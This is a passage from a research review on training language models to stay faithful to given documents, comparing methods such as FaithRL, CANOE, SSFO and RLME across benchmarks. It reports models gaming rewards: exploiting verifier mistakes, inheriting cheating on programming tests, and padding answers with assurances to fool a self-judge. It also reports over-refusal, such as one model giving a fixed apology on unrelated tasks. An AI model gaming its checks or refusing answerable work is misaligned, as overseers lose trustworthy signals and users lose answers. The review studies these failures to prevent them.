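A reward for the final answer alone is the same whether the model read the documents or guessed correctly. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li et al., 2026) therefore checks the reasoning as well. Its questions come from the MuSiQue dataset, and each requires several facts from a set of documents. MuSiQue includes the steps needed to answer each question, and a language model turns these into a list of evidence. For the question of when the writer of the song "Crazy Little Thing Called Love" died, the evidence is that Freddie Mercury wrote the song and that he died in 1991. For some questions, a necessary document is missing, and the right response is "I don't know".

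The reward for the final answer depends on the model's accuracy before training. If the model answered correctly in a fraction x₀ of cases and wrongly in a fraction y₀, a correct response earns y₀, a needless refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −x₀. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B was right 54.1% of the time on MuSiQue and wrong 32.8% of the time, so guessing at an answerable question has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the guess has more than a 0.541 / (0.541 + 0.328), or 62%, chance of being right. With a plain reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else, guessing at an answerable question has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

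GRPO converts these rewards into advantages, and a verifier then decides which reasoning steps they apply to. In the version that worked best, a positive advantage applies only to steps that the evidence supports, and a negative advantage only to unsupported steps. Suppose the model correctly names Mercury as the song's writer but gives the year of his death as 1981. The step naming Mercury receives no penalty. If the model instead names the wrong writer but still arrives at 1991, the wrong step receives no credit even though the answer is right. BALTO similarly penalises only the smallest wrong part of a claim.

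The verifier counts a step as supported only if the evidence needed to answer the question supports it. A sentence that accurately reports another fact from the documents, such as the year of the song's release, counts as unfaithful. The method therefore rewards relevance as well as faithfulness.

Gui and colleagues trained two models on MuSiQue and tested them on it and two similar datasets. The table shows the average percentages of correct and wrong responses; the rest were needless refusals. TruthRL gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, and KnowRL adds a reward for factual reasoning.

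| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: correct / wrong | Qwen2.5 7B: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 / 30.4 | 67.8 / 16.2 |
| GRPO | 80.7 / 16.1 | 82.8 / 14.4 |
| TruthRL | 81.2 / 13.1 | 82.2 / 9.3 |
| KnowRL | 78.7 / 17.7 | 75.8 / 20.1 |
| FaithRL | 84.3 / 9.8 | 82.4 / 7.3 |

FaithRL gives the fewest wrong answers for both models, and for Qwen it gives about as many correct ones as plain GRPO. Gui and colleagues emphasise a combined score, but they prove that maximising their reward is equivalent to maximising that score, so FaithRL trains directly for it and the other methods don't. The separate percentages of correct and wrong answers are therefore more informative.

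When Qwen2.5 7B was trained with the faithfulness reward, the share of supported reasoning steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while under GRPO and TruthRL it barely changed. Improving a model's answers evidently doesn't make its reasoning better supported. However, the 82.5% was measured on the training questions, and the method directly rewards supported steps.

Most of the drop in wrong answers seems to come from the reward for the final answer. Adding only that reward to GRPO cut Qwen's wrong answers from 14.4% to 8.8%, but lowered correctness by 3 points. Weighting the steps alone cut wrong answers only to 12.0% and lowered correctness by 5 points. Using both cut wrong answers to 7.3% without the loss of correctness. Gui and colleagues don't fully explain why two changes that each reduce correctness don't reduce it when combined.

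The extra checking added 13.7% to the computing time. The need for annotated evidence is a harder obstacle to wider use, because ordinary documents don't have it. For instance, a summary of a contract has no fixed chain of facts to compare each step with.

### When a verifier gives undeserved credit

A model can exploit what a reward leaves out by writing fragments, padding or very short answers. It can also exploit a verifier's mistakes, and research on topics other than faithfulness has measured this most directly.

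Random mistakes by the verifier do limited harm. If it passes a fraction a of good answers and a fraction b of bad ones, good answers still earn more on average as long as a is larger than b. A balanced accuracy of 75%, about what MiniCheck achieved, corresponds to a − b = 0.5. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on noisy rewards, reports experiments with randomly wrong verdicts on computer programs. When a − b was positive, models still learned, but more slowly or to a lower final level. They didn't learn when it was zero, and they collapsed when it was negative. In another experiment, most models tolerated wrong verdicts on 40% of the questions, but Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%.

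As with preference pairs, systematic mistakes are more dangerous than random ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) demonstrates this with a toy task in which a model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, and the verifier checks only the last pair. The verifier never rejects a correct answer, but it gives an answer with only the last pair right the same reward as a perfect one. In a GRPO group containing only these two kinds of answer, every advantage is zero. A faithfulness verifier that checked only the last sentence of each summary would have the same effect, and one that misses a changed detail in a copied sentence has it to a lesser degree.

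*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks reward hacking during realistic training. Its models answered medical questions, and a verifier checked each response against a checklist. A panel of stronger models scored the same responses, but its scores were not used in training. With a weak verifier, the rate of undeserved credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, and the pattern was similar across three model sizes. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with a strong verifier was still improving at the end of training.

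A verifier's error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of its error rate afterwards. The checklists covered more than faithfulness, so the figures may not apply to summaries or answers based on documents. But the weak verifier's reward kept rising while the answers got worse, and a developer who watched only that reward would have chosen the wrong checkpoint.

*Checking the Checkers* calls this *divergence*, and uses *plateau* for cases where true quality stalls as the reward rises. The synthesis also reports that models can inherit cheating from earlier fine-tuning. In a programming experiment, six models were fine-tuned on example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A summariser may likewise start with habits that its verifier misses, although it can't tamper with the verifier as those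 models could with their tests.

Detecting divergence early requires a second, more accurate score for the same answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses a task with exact rules, in which the model explains the decisions of access policies written as code. In each training run, the reward comes from one of seven deliberately flawed verifiers, such as one that checks only the outcome, one that applies an outdated policy, or a language model acting as judge. An exact verifier also scores every answer, so the gap between reward and truth is visible at each step. A similar experiment on faithfulness could use passages built from known facts, as CANOE does. If answers were limited to a fixed set of statements, a program could determine exactly which ones the passage supports, while a verifier such as MiniCheck supplied the reward.

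## Transfer tests: do the gains hold on other tasks, languages and conflicts?

Developers who train a model on questions about altered Wikipedia facts usually want it to be faithful in other work too. Suppose a model has learned to give short answers about passages like the altered one on Apollo 11. A test can depart from this training in at least five ways:

- The text can come from a new source, such as a contract or a set of search results.
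- The task can have a new format, such as a multiple-choice question or a summary.
- The answer can be longer.
- The passage and question can be in another language.
- The conflict can be of a new kind. For example, the passage can defend a false scientific claim instead of swapping a name or a date.

Most published tests change several of these factors at once, so it is seldom clear which change caused a poor score. The counterfactual part of FaithEval differs from ConFiQA in three of the five. It has 1,000 multiple-choice questions adapted from school science exams, each with a passage that supports a wrong option.

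### New kinds of conflict

Goyal and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether training on one kind of conflict helps with another. They added questions about passages with swapped names to an ordinary instruction-tuning set. The model then relied more on the context when answering questions, but not in other kinds of conflict.

One would expect this if the model learned a narrow rule, such as giving the unexpected name when a passage contains one. That rule doesn't help when the model is told to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", because the prompt has no passage and no name.

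Scores in Tang and colleagues' SSFO study show the same pattern for Context-DPO, which trains on pairs that differ only in the swapped facts. On NQ-Swap, where the passages also have swapped names, Context-DPO raised the scores of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B by 9.2, 2.8 and 11.9 points. On MemoTrap, where the model has to give a familiar saying an unusual ending, the scores changed by −0.7, +1.2 and −1.1 points.

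SSFO's training passages contain no planted errors, so both tests involve a kind of conflict it was not trained on. It gained 7.7, 4.8 and 18.9 points on NQ-Swap and 2.7, 3.5 and 2.9 on MemoTrap. Training a model to prefer the passage in general therefore seems to carry over to MemoTrap's sayings slightly better than training it on swapped names does, though the gains are still small.

### One comparison on eleven datasets

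Si and colleagues made the widest comparison in the CANOE study, testing four training methods on eleven datasets. They ran ordinary SFT and CANOE on the same 10,000 synthetic questions, Context-DPO with its published code, and SCOPE on 10,000 XSum articles. The table shows each model's score before training and the change in points afterward, first for Llama 3 8B and then for Qwen2.5 7B. In the first five rows, a response counts as correct if it contains the expected answer or option. The last three rows give the share of responses that MiniCheck found fully supported.

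| Test | Untrained | SFT | Context-DPO | SCOPE | CANOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA (false facts) | 58.2 / 61.0 | +12.1 / +8.8 | +14.7 / +9.6 | +6.4 / −13.1 | +22.7 / +14.2 |
| Same questions, true passages | 59.3 / 68.4 | +0.6 / +8.2 | +0.2 / +9.8 | +9.4 / −7.5 | +25.6 / +15.1 |
| Natural Questions, swapped names | 45.2 / 68.2 | +20.5 / −2.9 | +17.1 / +1.9 | +15.4 / −12.9 | +28.2 / +8.2 |
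| FaithEval (false science) | 52.0 / 56.1 | −9.0 / −5.8 | −14.5 / −10.4 | +3.7 / −3.8 | +22.6 / +14.4 |
| Retrieved passages (four datasets) | 44.8 / 45.3 | −23.8 / −3.6 | −1.0 / −1.6 | +1.4 / +0.7 | +6.9 / +4.9 |
| XSum (summaries) | 64.2 / 63.4 | −2.0 / −8.2 | +1.0 / −3.2 | +6.1 / +4.9 | +10.2 / +9.0 |
| WikiLarge (simplification) | 77.1 / 57.8 | −2.9 / −6.5 | +1.1 / −4.4 | +3.2 / +14.2 | +7.3 / +28.3 |
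| CLAPNQ (long answers) | 58.5 / 61.2 | −3.2 / −4.0 | +0.6 / +1.6 | +1.3 / +2.0 | +6.4 / +4.0 |

Context-DPO improved results on the tests most similar to its training pairs but worsened them on FaithEval. Llama's accuracy rose from 58.2% to 72.9% on ConFiQA and fell from 52.0% to 37.5% on FaithEval.

The fall may have happened because the model became worse at answering multiple-choice questions, rather than because it trusted its memory more. FaithEval is scored by checking for the correct option in the response, and Context-DPO's training answers are all short sentences built from templates. Testing the model on the same questions with true passages would help to settle this. If accuracy fell there too, the format would be a likely cause.

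The worst failure in the table came after SFT. Llama's accuracy on questions with retrieved passages fell from 44.8% to 21.0%, and on TriviaQA, one of the four datasets in that average, it fell from 60.2% to 26.3%. Shorter answers may explain some of this drop, because a longer response is more likely to contain the expected words. Si and colleagues found that CANOE's long answers scored 9.0 points higher on average than its short answers to the same questions, though the training was the same. But Llama's exact-match score, which favours short answers, also fell after SFT, from 31.1% to 19.2%, so SFT must have made at least some of its answers worse.

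These retrieved passages don't always contain the answer, and a correct answer from memory still earns points. A model that had learned to keep strictly to the passage would lose those points even though it was behaving as intended. This could explain part of SFT's loss. Because answers from memory count, CANOE's gain of 6.9 points here is not purely a gain in faithfulness.

In the CANOE comparison, SFT gains 12 points on ConFiQA to reach 70.3%, and Context-DPO reaches 72.9%. Bi and colleagues had concluded that SFT can't teach a model to be faithful, because it barely changed their models' scores. The two studies used different examples for SFT, and Si and colleagues count a response as correct even if it also mentions the original fact, but the gain is still hard to reconcile with that conclusion. In this comparison, SFT and DPO differed more in how they changed Llama's answers on retrieved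 passages.

### How much of CANOE's gain is transfer

CANOE was the only method in the table to improve both models on every dataset. However, its gains on the two ConFiQA tests, with and without false facts, are weak evidence of transfer because those tests are close to its training data. CANOE's training questions use the same 41 relations as ConFiQA, and both take their subjects from the most-visited Wikipedia pages.

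The row for true passages also shows that much of the gain has little to do with conflict. CANOE raised Llama's score by 25.6 points when the passages were true and by 22.7 when they were false. A true passage rarely contradicts what the model remembers, so the model must mostly have become better at finding and stating the answer.

FaithEval is a more convincing test, because CANOE's training data contains neither multiple-choice questions nor passages that argue for false science. However, Si and colleagues tested CANOE with the system prompt from its training, which tells the model to reason before it answers, while the other models received ordinary prompts for each task. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the training and the prompt. Reasoning first might help an untrained model on FaithEval too, and testing the untrained models with CANOE's prompt would show by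 how much.

### From short answers to long ones, and back

Context-DPO teaches a model to put the right name in a sentence, and its effect on longer writing depends on the kind of writing. Llama's MiniCheck faithfulness scores changed by about one point at most on summaries, simplifications and long answers, while Qwen's fell by 3 to 4 points on summaries and simplifications. In the SSFO study, however, Context-DPO raised the share of long ELI5 explanations that GPT-4 judged faithful from 59.8% to 66.4% for Llama, from 41.3% to 49.3% for Qwen, and from 52.1% to 66.3% for Mistral.

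The two studies used different judges, so their results may not disagree. If they don't, the likely reason is that ELI5, unlike summarization, still gives the model a question to answer. ELI5 answers are longer than those in ConFiQA, but the model has to do much the same thing in both, which is to find the information in the passages that is relevant to the question.

SCOPE tested transfer in the other direction, training on summaries and testing on other tasks. It raised Qwen's simplification score by 14.2 points, almost three times the gain on XSum, the source of the training data. But it lowered Qwen's ConFiQA score by 13.1 points, while the same training helped Llama in all eight rows of the results. A method that transfers in one model family may therefore not transfer in another.

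CANOE trains the model to write a long answer alongside each short one, and its gains on long outputs range from 4.0 to 28.3 points. In one example from CLAPNQ, which asks what Greeks say when they break plates, Qwen without CANOE training replied that the passages don't mention it. The trained model cited a character in a sitcom episode who breaks plates and shouts "Opa!", and suggested that this might be a common phrase in Greek culture. The second answer is more useful and is hedged, but a sitcom scene is weak evidence of what Greeks say.

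### New languages

Tang and colleagues trained SSFO on about 800 English pairs and tested it in Spanish and Chinese. They ran several rivals on the same tests. The Spanish test, XQuAD, consists of translated SQuAD questions and passages, which makes SQuAD itself a useful comparison in English. Each cell gives the percentage of responses that contain the expected answer, for Llama 3 8B and then Qwen2.5 7B:

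| Training | English (SQuAD) | Spanish (XQuAD) | Chinese (DuReader) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 / 90.3 | 78.6 / 78.9 | 78.8 / 81.5 |
| Trust-Align | 50.9 / 80.3 | 20.2 / 75.2 | 8.1 / 73.6 |
| SCOPE | 68.8 / 78.5 | 69.7 / 85.0 | 73.9 / 89.3 |
| Context-DPO | 89.9 / 91.8 | 83.0 / 79.9 | 84.4 / 82.8 |
| SSFO | 89.0 / 92.0 | 83.1 / 79.8 | 84.9 / 83.3 |

SSFO improved Llama's answers by 4.5 points in Spanish and 6.1 in Chinese, but Qwen's by only 0.9 and 1.8. Context-DPO did almost as well in both languages, although its training pairs are short English sentences written by a program. If its losses on FaithEval do come from a lack of faithfulness, Context-DPO transfers better to new languages than to new kinds of conflict.

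Trust-Align trains models to cite documents and to refuse when the documents lack the answer. It scores poorly in other languages, at least partly because the tests also switch from its own task to ordinary reading questions. With Llama, its Spanish score is 20.2%, down from 78.6%. The same model lost 37 points on SQuAD in English, so the change of language can account for only about 21 of the 58 points lost in Spanish. With Qwen, Trust-Align lost more in English than in Spanish.

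With Qwen, SCOPE lost 12 points in English but gained 6 on the translated questions. Nothing in the method would make a model read Spanish better and English worse, so the scores probably depend on something else, such as how much of the passage the model repeats.

One of the study's examples points to the same weakness in the measure. The question asks what people often call cultural imperialism, and the passage describes it as a country's influence on social and cultural circles, "its soft power", which changes another country's worldview. SSFO repeats most of this sentence, in English and in Spanish. Context-DPO's Spanish answer is that the term alludes to the influence of one country's culture on another's society, which transforms its worldview. Tang and colleagues label this answer a hallucination, but it is a fair paraphrase of the passage, except that it doesn't mention soft power.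 Scoring answers by whether they contain the expected words favours a model that copies whole sentences, whatever the language.

CANOE's Chinese results don't have this weakness, because GPT-4o judged the answers. Si and colleagues tested two question-answering sets and a set of meeting summaries from LongBench, a collection of tasks with long documents. Llama and Qwen gained between 8 and 10 points on the questions. On the summaries, Llama rose from 42.2 to 65.2 and Qwen from 45.5 to 66.5, which put the seven-billion-parameter Qwen ahead of the 72-billion-parameter version without CANOE training (57.1). These tests change the language, source and length of the document together, but there is less need to separate the three when a model improves despite all of them. The extra reasoning in CANOE's prompt may again have contributed to the gains.

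Translation offers another test, since a translation should contain nothing that the source sentence doesn't support. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model on preference pairs built around its hallucinated translations. This reduced hallucinations by 96% on average across five language pairs. The reduction was 89% in three target languages absent from the preference data, so almost all of the gain carried over. In translation research, though, a hallucination usually means output that is largely unrelated to the source, which is easier to recognise than one wrong date in an otherwise accurate summary.

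### Requests that have little to do with faithfulness

A model that keeps to its passages is of limited use if it can no longer follow other instructions. FollowBench tests this by adding requirements to a request one at a time, over five levels, and counting how many levels in a row the model satisfies from the start. Tang and colleagues report these averages:

| Training | Training examples | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
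|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| Trust-Align | about 15,000 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| SCOPE | about 5,000 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Context-DPO | about 5,000 | 2.46 | 2.64 |
| SSFO | about 800 | 2.70 | 2.70 |

In one FollowBench task, the model has to classify a short biography of a New York politician, judge its tone and list the names in it. Trust-Align's model replied with an apology that it couldn't find an answer in the search results, although the prompt contained none. The model had evidently learned from its training pairs to give this fixed apology even on tasks very different from the one the apology was meant for.

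Tang and colleagues attribute SSFO's good result to its small training set. The table only partly supports this, because SCOPE and Context-DPO used about the same number of examples but scored at opposite ends of the scale. SCOPE starts with ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers for a single task, while Context-DPO does not. This difference seems to explain the results better than the number of examples does.

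SCOPE also shows that gains in other languages don't guarantee gains on other tasks. With Qwen, it scored highest of all the methods in Spanish and Chinese but lowest on general instructions.

*Dancing in Chains* found a similar loss in Vicuna-7B. It also notes that the model did better on the context-dependent tasks partly because it had learned their prompt template, which it hadn't followed before. Learning a template raises the score on every test that uses it but doesn't help with other requests.

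### Rewarding support in general terms

One way to avoid teaching a model a narrow rule is to describe faithfulness in words and reward it directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) give an evaluator model the context, the question and the answer, then ask it a general yes-or-no question, such as whether the context supports the answer even if the answer seems false. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator assigns to "yes", so a probability of 90% gives a reward of −0.11 and 30% gives −1.20. The evaluator can be the model in training, so the method, called RLME, needs no labelled answers.

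Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without instruction tuning, on 1,600 examples from eight reading-comprehension datasets. They rewarded one version only for matching the labelled answer and gave the other an additional reward from the evaluator. They tested both on new questions from the same eight datasets and on 300 counterfactual questions from FaithEval, which they did not use in training.

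| Training | Eight training datasets | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 28.2 |
| Labelled answers | 62.1 | 61.8 |
| Labelled answers and evaluator | 57.0 | 70.4 |

The reward for support added 8.6 points on a kind of question the model was not trained on. With 300 questions, this gain is a little over twice the standard error, so it is probably real, but its true size could be much smaller or larger. There is no FaithEval score for a model trained with the evaluator alone.

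Training on ordinary reading tasks accounts for 33.6 of the 42.2 points gained. By contrast, FaithEval scores fell after SFT and Context-DPO, but the starting models differed. A base model has to learn to answer questions in the required form, whereas Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B had already been instruction-tuned, so further training could weaken abilities they already had.

The added reward lowered average accuracy on the familiar datasets. Almost two thirds of that decline came from DROP, where accuracy fell from 50.7% to 24.2%. DROP questions often require counting or arithmetic, so the answer may not appear in the passage. An evaluator that checks for support in the text could easily score such answers too low, although Rentschler and Roberts don't test this.

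They kept the labelled answers because, in an experiment with school mathematics, a model's performance improved and then collapsed when it judged its own work, while its reward continued to rise. The model had learned to fill its solutions with assurances that the conclusion was the only logical one. Averaging the verdicts of four evaluators didn't prevent the collapse, but showing the evaluator the correct answer in 1% of the prompts largely did.

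Another of their mathematics experiments shows why a test has to differ from the training data. During training, each prompt contained a question and its correct answer. At test time, the correct answer was replaced with a random one from another question. Models rewarded for correct answers had learned to produce reasoning that supported whatever answer the prompt contained, so they would have scored very well on prompts like those in training. A model rewarded for reasoning that leads logically from the question to the answer still solved over 80% of the problems when given random answers.

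### The choice of algorithm

These methods differ in their data as well as their algorithm. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of the algorithm. They trained the same fine-tuned version of the original LLaMA 7B on the same general and safety preferences with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. PPO is the older form of reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. KTO resembles DPO but learns from single answers marked as good or bad, and ORPO combines SFT with a penalty on rejected answers.

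One test uses summaries of 1,311 Reddit posts, although fewer than 1% of the training prompts involved summarising. HHEM-2.1-Open, which detects unsupported claims, passed these percentages of the summaries. The temperature controls how often the model picks a word other than the most likely one.

| Temperature | SFT only | PPO | DPO | ORPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83.0 | 83.2 | 82.8 | 82.9 | 82.9 |
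| 1.0 | 75.8 | 80.5 | 81.2 | 80.9 | 80.5 |

At the low temperature, the four algorithms and SFT perform about equally well. At the high temperature, all four algorithms beat SFT by about 5 points and again hardly differ from one another. Janiak and colleagues suggest that preference training makes models overconfident, so that a higher temperature changes their output less. If so, the four algorithms make the summaries less vulnerable to random word choices but don't make the model more faithful.

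Janiak and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO generalise best in "factuality". They base this mainly on general instructions, where a judge compared each response with a reference answer for accuracy and completeness. The finding doesn't carry over to faithfulness to a given text.

The result is also consistent with the damage that Zahraei and colleagues found after DPO, because Reddit posts mostly describe the writer's own life and so seldom conflict with anything the model learned in training. The training preferences concerned general instructions and safety, so the comparison gives little evidence about which algorithm would work best with pairs built for faithfulness.

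### Comparisons run by the winner

In both the CANOE and SSFO tables, the study's own method does best overall, and neither study includes the other's method. Si and colleagues retrained the competing methods, which keeps the base models the same, but researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method than someone else's. Tang and colleagues downloaded the official models for Trust-Align and Context-DPO and retrained only SCOPE. A released model is what its developers intended, but it may need the prompt format it was trained with. Trust-Align's model learned to answer from search results and cite them, which XQuAD and FollowBench don't require.

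Both studies tested Context-DPO on Natural Questions with swapped names, so their results can be compared. For Llama 3 8B, one found a gain of 17.1 points and the other 9.2, and for Qwen2.5 7B the gains were 1.9 and 2.8. Both teams therefore found that Context-DPO helps Llama substantially and Qwen slightly, and neither had an interest in making it look good. However, without Context-DPO, Llama scores 45.2% in one study and 73.5% in the other, although both count any response containing the substituted name as correct. Differences within one table are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between tables.

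### What the successful methods have in common

Varied training tasks may explain CANOE's wide gains. When Si and colleagues replaced one of its harder question types with the same number of simpler questions, average scores on short answers fell by 3 to 5 points. This swap kept the amount of data constant but changed both difficulty and variety. The averages also combine ConFiQA, which is close to the training data, with FaithEval, which isn't, so they can't show whether variety matters more on unfamiliar tests.

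CANOE, SSFO and RLME also all train on answers that the model wrote itself. SFT on CANOE's questions is a partial control, because it keeps the questions but takes the target answers from the dataset. SFT made both models worse on FaithEval, on retrieved passages and on all three long tasks, while CANOE made them better. But plain GRPO on those questions also used the model's own answers, and it reduced long answers to fragments. Context-DPO uses answers written by a program and still did well in other languages and on general instructions. Training a model on its own answers is therefore not enough to make the gains transfer, and it isn't always necessary.

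Another possible explanation for the failures is that training narrows the form of the answer. SFT taught the model to give bare answers, plain GRPO taught it to give fragments, and Trust-Align taught it an apology that it then used everywhere. By contrast, CANOE requires both a long and a short answer each time, and SSFO's answers keep the model's usual style. A study could test this explanation by training on the same passages and facts, with answers in either one fixed form or many, and comparing the results on FaithEval and FollowBench, but none of these studies does so.

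Small updates are the third candidate. SSFO's few hundred pairs fit this idea, but CANOE's training involved about 140,000 answers, seven to each of 10,000 questions, twice over. Goyal and colleagues limited updates to the parts of the model that direct attention. This improved reliance on the context in some tasks but could lower scores on standard benchmarks.

The closest thing to a controlled test of this idea is SynTra, an older method that Jones, Palangi and colleagues introduced in *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (2023). They used an artificial retrieval task on which a program can easily detect unsupported answers. On this task they optimised a system message, a learned set of numbers placed before every request, and left the model itself unchanged. The message then reduced unsupported claims in all three real summarisation tasks for two models with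 13 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the whole model on the artificial task instead could increase unsupported claims in the real tasks. Both approaches used the same training task, so the difference must come from how much of the model could change during training.

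## Tests for side effects: copying, refusing and trusting wrong texts

Training can raise a model's faithfulness score while pushing it towards refusing every request, copying out the document's first paragraph, or giving a single safe fact and stopping. None of these habits produces an unsupported claim. A model that really has learned to follow its text will also follow it when the text is wrong.

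Suppose a doctor needs ten facts from a long hospital letter, and four models summarise it. In this invented example, the three models that make no errors are less useful than the one that does:

| Summary | Claims | Supported claims | Needed facts included | Words copied from the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12 | 9 | 8 | 60% |
| Very short summary | 4 | 4 | 4 | 60% |
| Copy of the opening | 10 | 10 | 5 | 100% |
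| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Counting the needed facts in each answer exposes all three problems, but somebody has to list those facts first. Song and colleagues could count them for Trust-Align because their questions came with lists of expected claims. Most documents have no such list, so researchers often use length and overlap with the source instead, which a program can measure.

### Shorter answers

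Researchers can compare two models at equal length by asking each for the same number of claims. If the fine-tuned model makes no errors in a four-claim summary but the original model doesn't either, training has only taught it to write less. Comparing responses that happen to be equally long is easier but less reliable, because a model may write its short responses mainly about easy documents.

A shorter answer isn't always worse. After Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with a yes-or-no reward, its biographies had less than half as many claims but almost as many correct ones. In other cases the lost words matter. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) includes summaries of an article that tells people with inflammatory bowel disease to stay hydrated. An ordinarily trained model wrote "Drink plenty of water to stay hydrated." The model with loss truncation wrote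 "Drink plenty of water." Both are faithful, but the second leaves out the reason.

### More copying

*FEQA* (2020) reports that summarisers make more factual errors in sentences that copy less from the source. A training method could therefore improve faithfulness just by making the model copy more. To check for this, Ladhak and colleagues trained models that copy to different degrees and compared other methods with them.

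They sorted the Gigaword headlines into four groups by the share of words that also appear in the article, and fine-tuned a separate BART model on each group. Three people judged each of 200 headlines per model. The table also includes loss truncation and Goyal and Durrett's method of masking unsupported words:

| Training data and method | Words copied (%) | Faithful, according to people (%) |
|---|---|---|
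| Quarter with least copying | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| Second quarter | 60.6 | 79.5 |
| Third quarter | 73.6 | 86.7 |
| Quarter with most copying | 86.9 | 89.2 |
| All headlines | 76.1 | 83.3 |
| All headlines, loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 |
| All headlines, masking | 78.2 | 86.3 |

The first four rows form a curve showing how faithful a model becomes when only the amount of copying in its training headlines changes. At 79.6% copied words, a straight line between the nearest two points gives 87.8% faithful, slightly more than loss truncation achieved. Masking also falls below the curve here, but it is above the curve on Wikihow, a set of how-to articles.

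Ladhak and colleagues conclude that such methods improve faithfulness mostly through copying, but their figures only partly support this. Moving along the curve from 76.1% to 79.6% copied words adds about 0.6 points of faithfulness, while loss truncation added 3.8. The ordinary model starts almost 4 points below the curve, so loss truncation may have fixed some other weakness. With 200 headlines per model, differences of a few points could also be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that neither method clearly beat a model trained on a well-chosen quarter of the data.

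Ladhak and colleagues also showed that a model can copy less without becoming less faithful. They generated a headline with each of the four models, scored the headlines with a verifier fine-tuned on human judgments, and kept the passing headline that copied least. The selected headlines copied 64.6% of their words and were 84.2% faithful, about 2.5 points above the curve.

Reporting copying alongside faithfulness is a weaker check than such a curve. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) changes how a model picks its words, without training it for faithfulness. In the paper's best-known comparison, on XSum, faithfulness rose by 29.9% and abstractiveness, the extent to which a summary uses its own words, fell by 7.3%, both in relative terms. The two percentages are on different scales, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the gain came from copying.

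Word overlap also misses some errors. A summary can use only words from the article and still connect them wrongly or leave out important content. For example, the fragments that Llama 3 8B copied after plain GRPO would score high on overlap but include hardly any of the needed facts.

### The same question with and without its answer

Refusals need a different kind of test because a refusal is right for some passages and wrong for others. Benchmarks usually take answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, so a model may do better on one set because its questions are easier. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with PFaithBench, which pairs each question with two nearly identical contexts, one *sufficient* to answer it and the other *insufficient*.

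One question is what year Massachusetts first required children to go to school. The sufficient context contains the phrase "the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852", followed by a list of Supreme Court cases. The insufficient context is the same but lacks the words "in Massachusetts in 1852". A faithful model should answer "1852" in the first case and "I don't know" in the second.

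Zhang and colleagues define two errors:

- *Over-answering* is the share of insufficient contexts for which the model gives any answer, right or wrong.
- *Over-abstention* is the share of sufficient contexts for which it declines to answer.

They also measure how often a model gets both halves of a pair right, answering correctly with one context and abstaining with the other. The benchmark has 3,344 pairs: 1,000 questions that require facts from several passages, 762 from SQuAD, and 791 from ConFiQA, each in a true and an altered version. For the first group, Zhang and colleagues replaced a necessary passage with an irrelevant one. For the others, a language model rewrote the passage to remove the answer, and two postgraduates discarded the rewrites that failed.

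Their 39 models are really 27, because they tested 12 of them both with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. All had instructions to use only the context. These are averages over the four parts of the benchmark, in percent:

| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7 | 8.7 | 33.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2 | 48.4 | 32.4 |
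| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0 | 7.5 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 33.8 | 8.1 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking | 56.4 | 4.0 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, thinking | 17.3 | 8.6 | 64.4 |

Llama over-answers and Olmo over-abstains, but their joint scores are almost the same. A test with only unanswerable questions would make Olmo look far better, and one with only answerable questions would favour Llama. Over-answering is more common than over-abstention, exceeding it in 34 of the 39 cases by the published averages, although Zhang and colleagues count 35. Thinking increased over-answering in 10 of the 12 models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on questions with known answers may be responsible, since it often treats an appropriate refusal as a wrong answer.

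Many of the unsupported answers are correct. On average, the Llama models gave an answer for 36.4% of the insufficient contexts and a correct answer for 14.7%. Some of these answers come from memory, but others are reasonable guesses from the remaining text. One altered passage gives the singer Camila Cabello's native language as Catalan, and Llama 3.3 70B answered "Catalan". Without that sentence, it answered "Spanish" because the passage mentions that she was born in Havana. Zhang and colleagues count this as over-answering, though a user who wanted a sensible inference might not.

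### How the mix of training data shifts the balance

Zhang and colleagues then trained models with GRPO on questions from the same sources. With an insufficient context, an abstention earns 1 and any answer earns −1. With a sufficient context, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. They varied the share of examples with a sufficient context, here called answering data. The table gives averages over the four parts of the benchmark for Llama 3.1 8B:

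| Answering data | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.7 | 8.7 | 33.4 |
| 0% | 5.1 | 74.4 | 0.0 |
| 25% | 16.3 | 15.7 | 52.8 |
| 50% | 13.1 | 14.5 | 62.2 |
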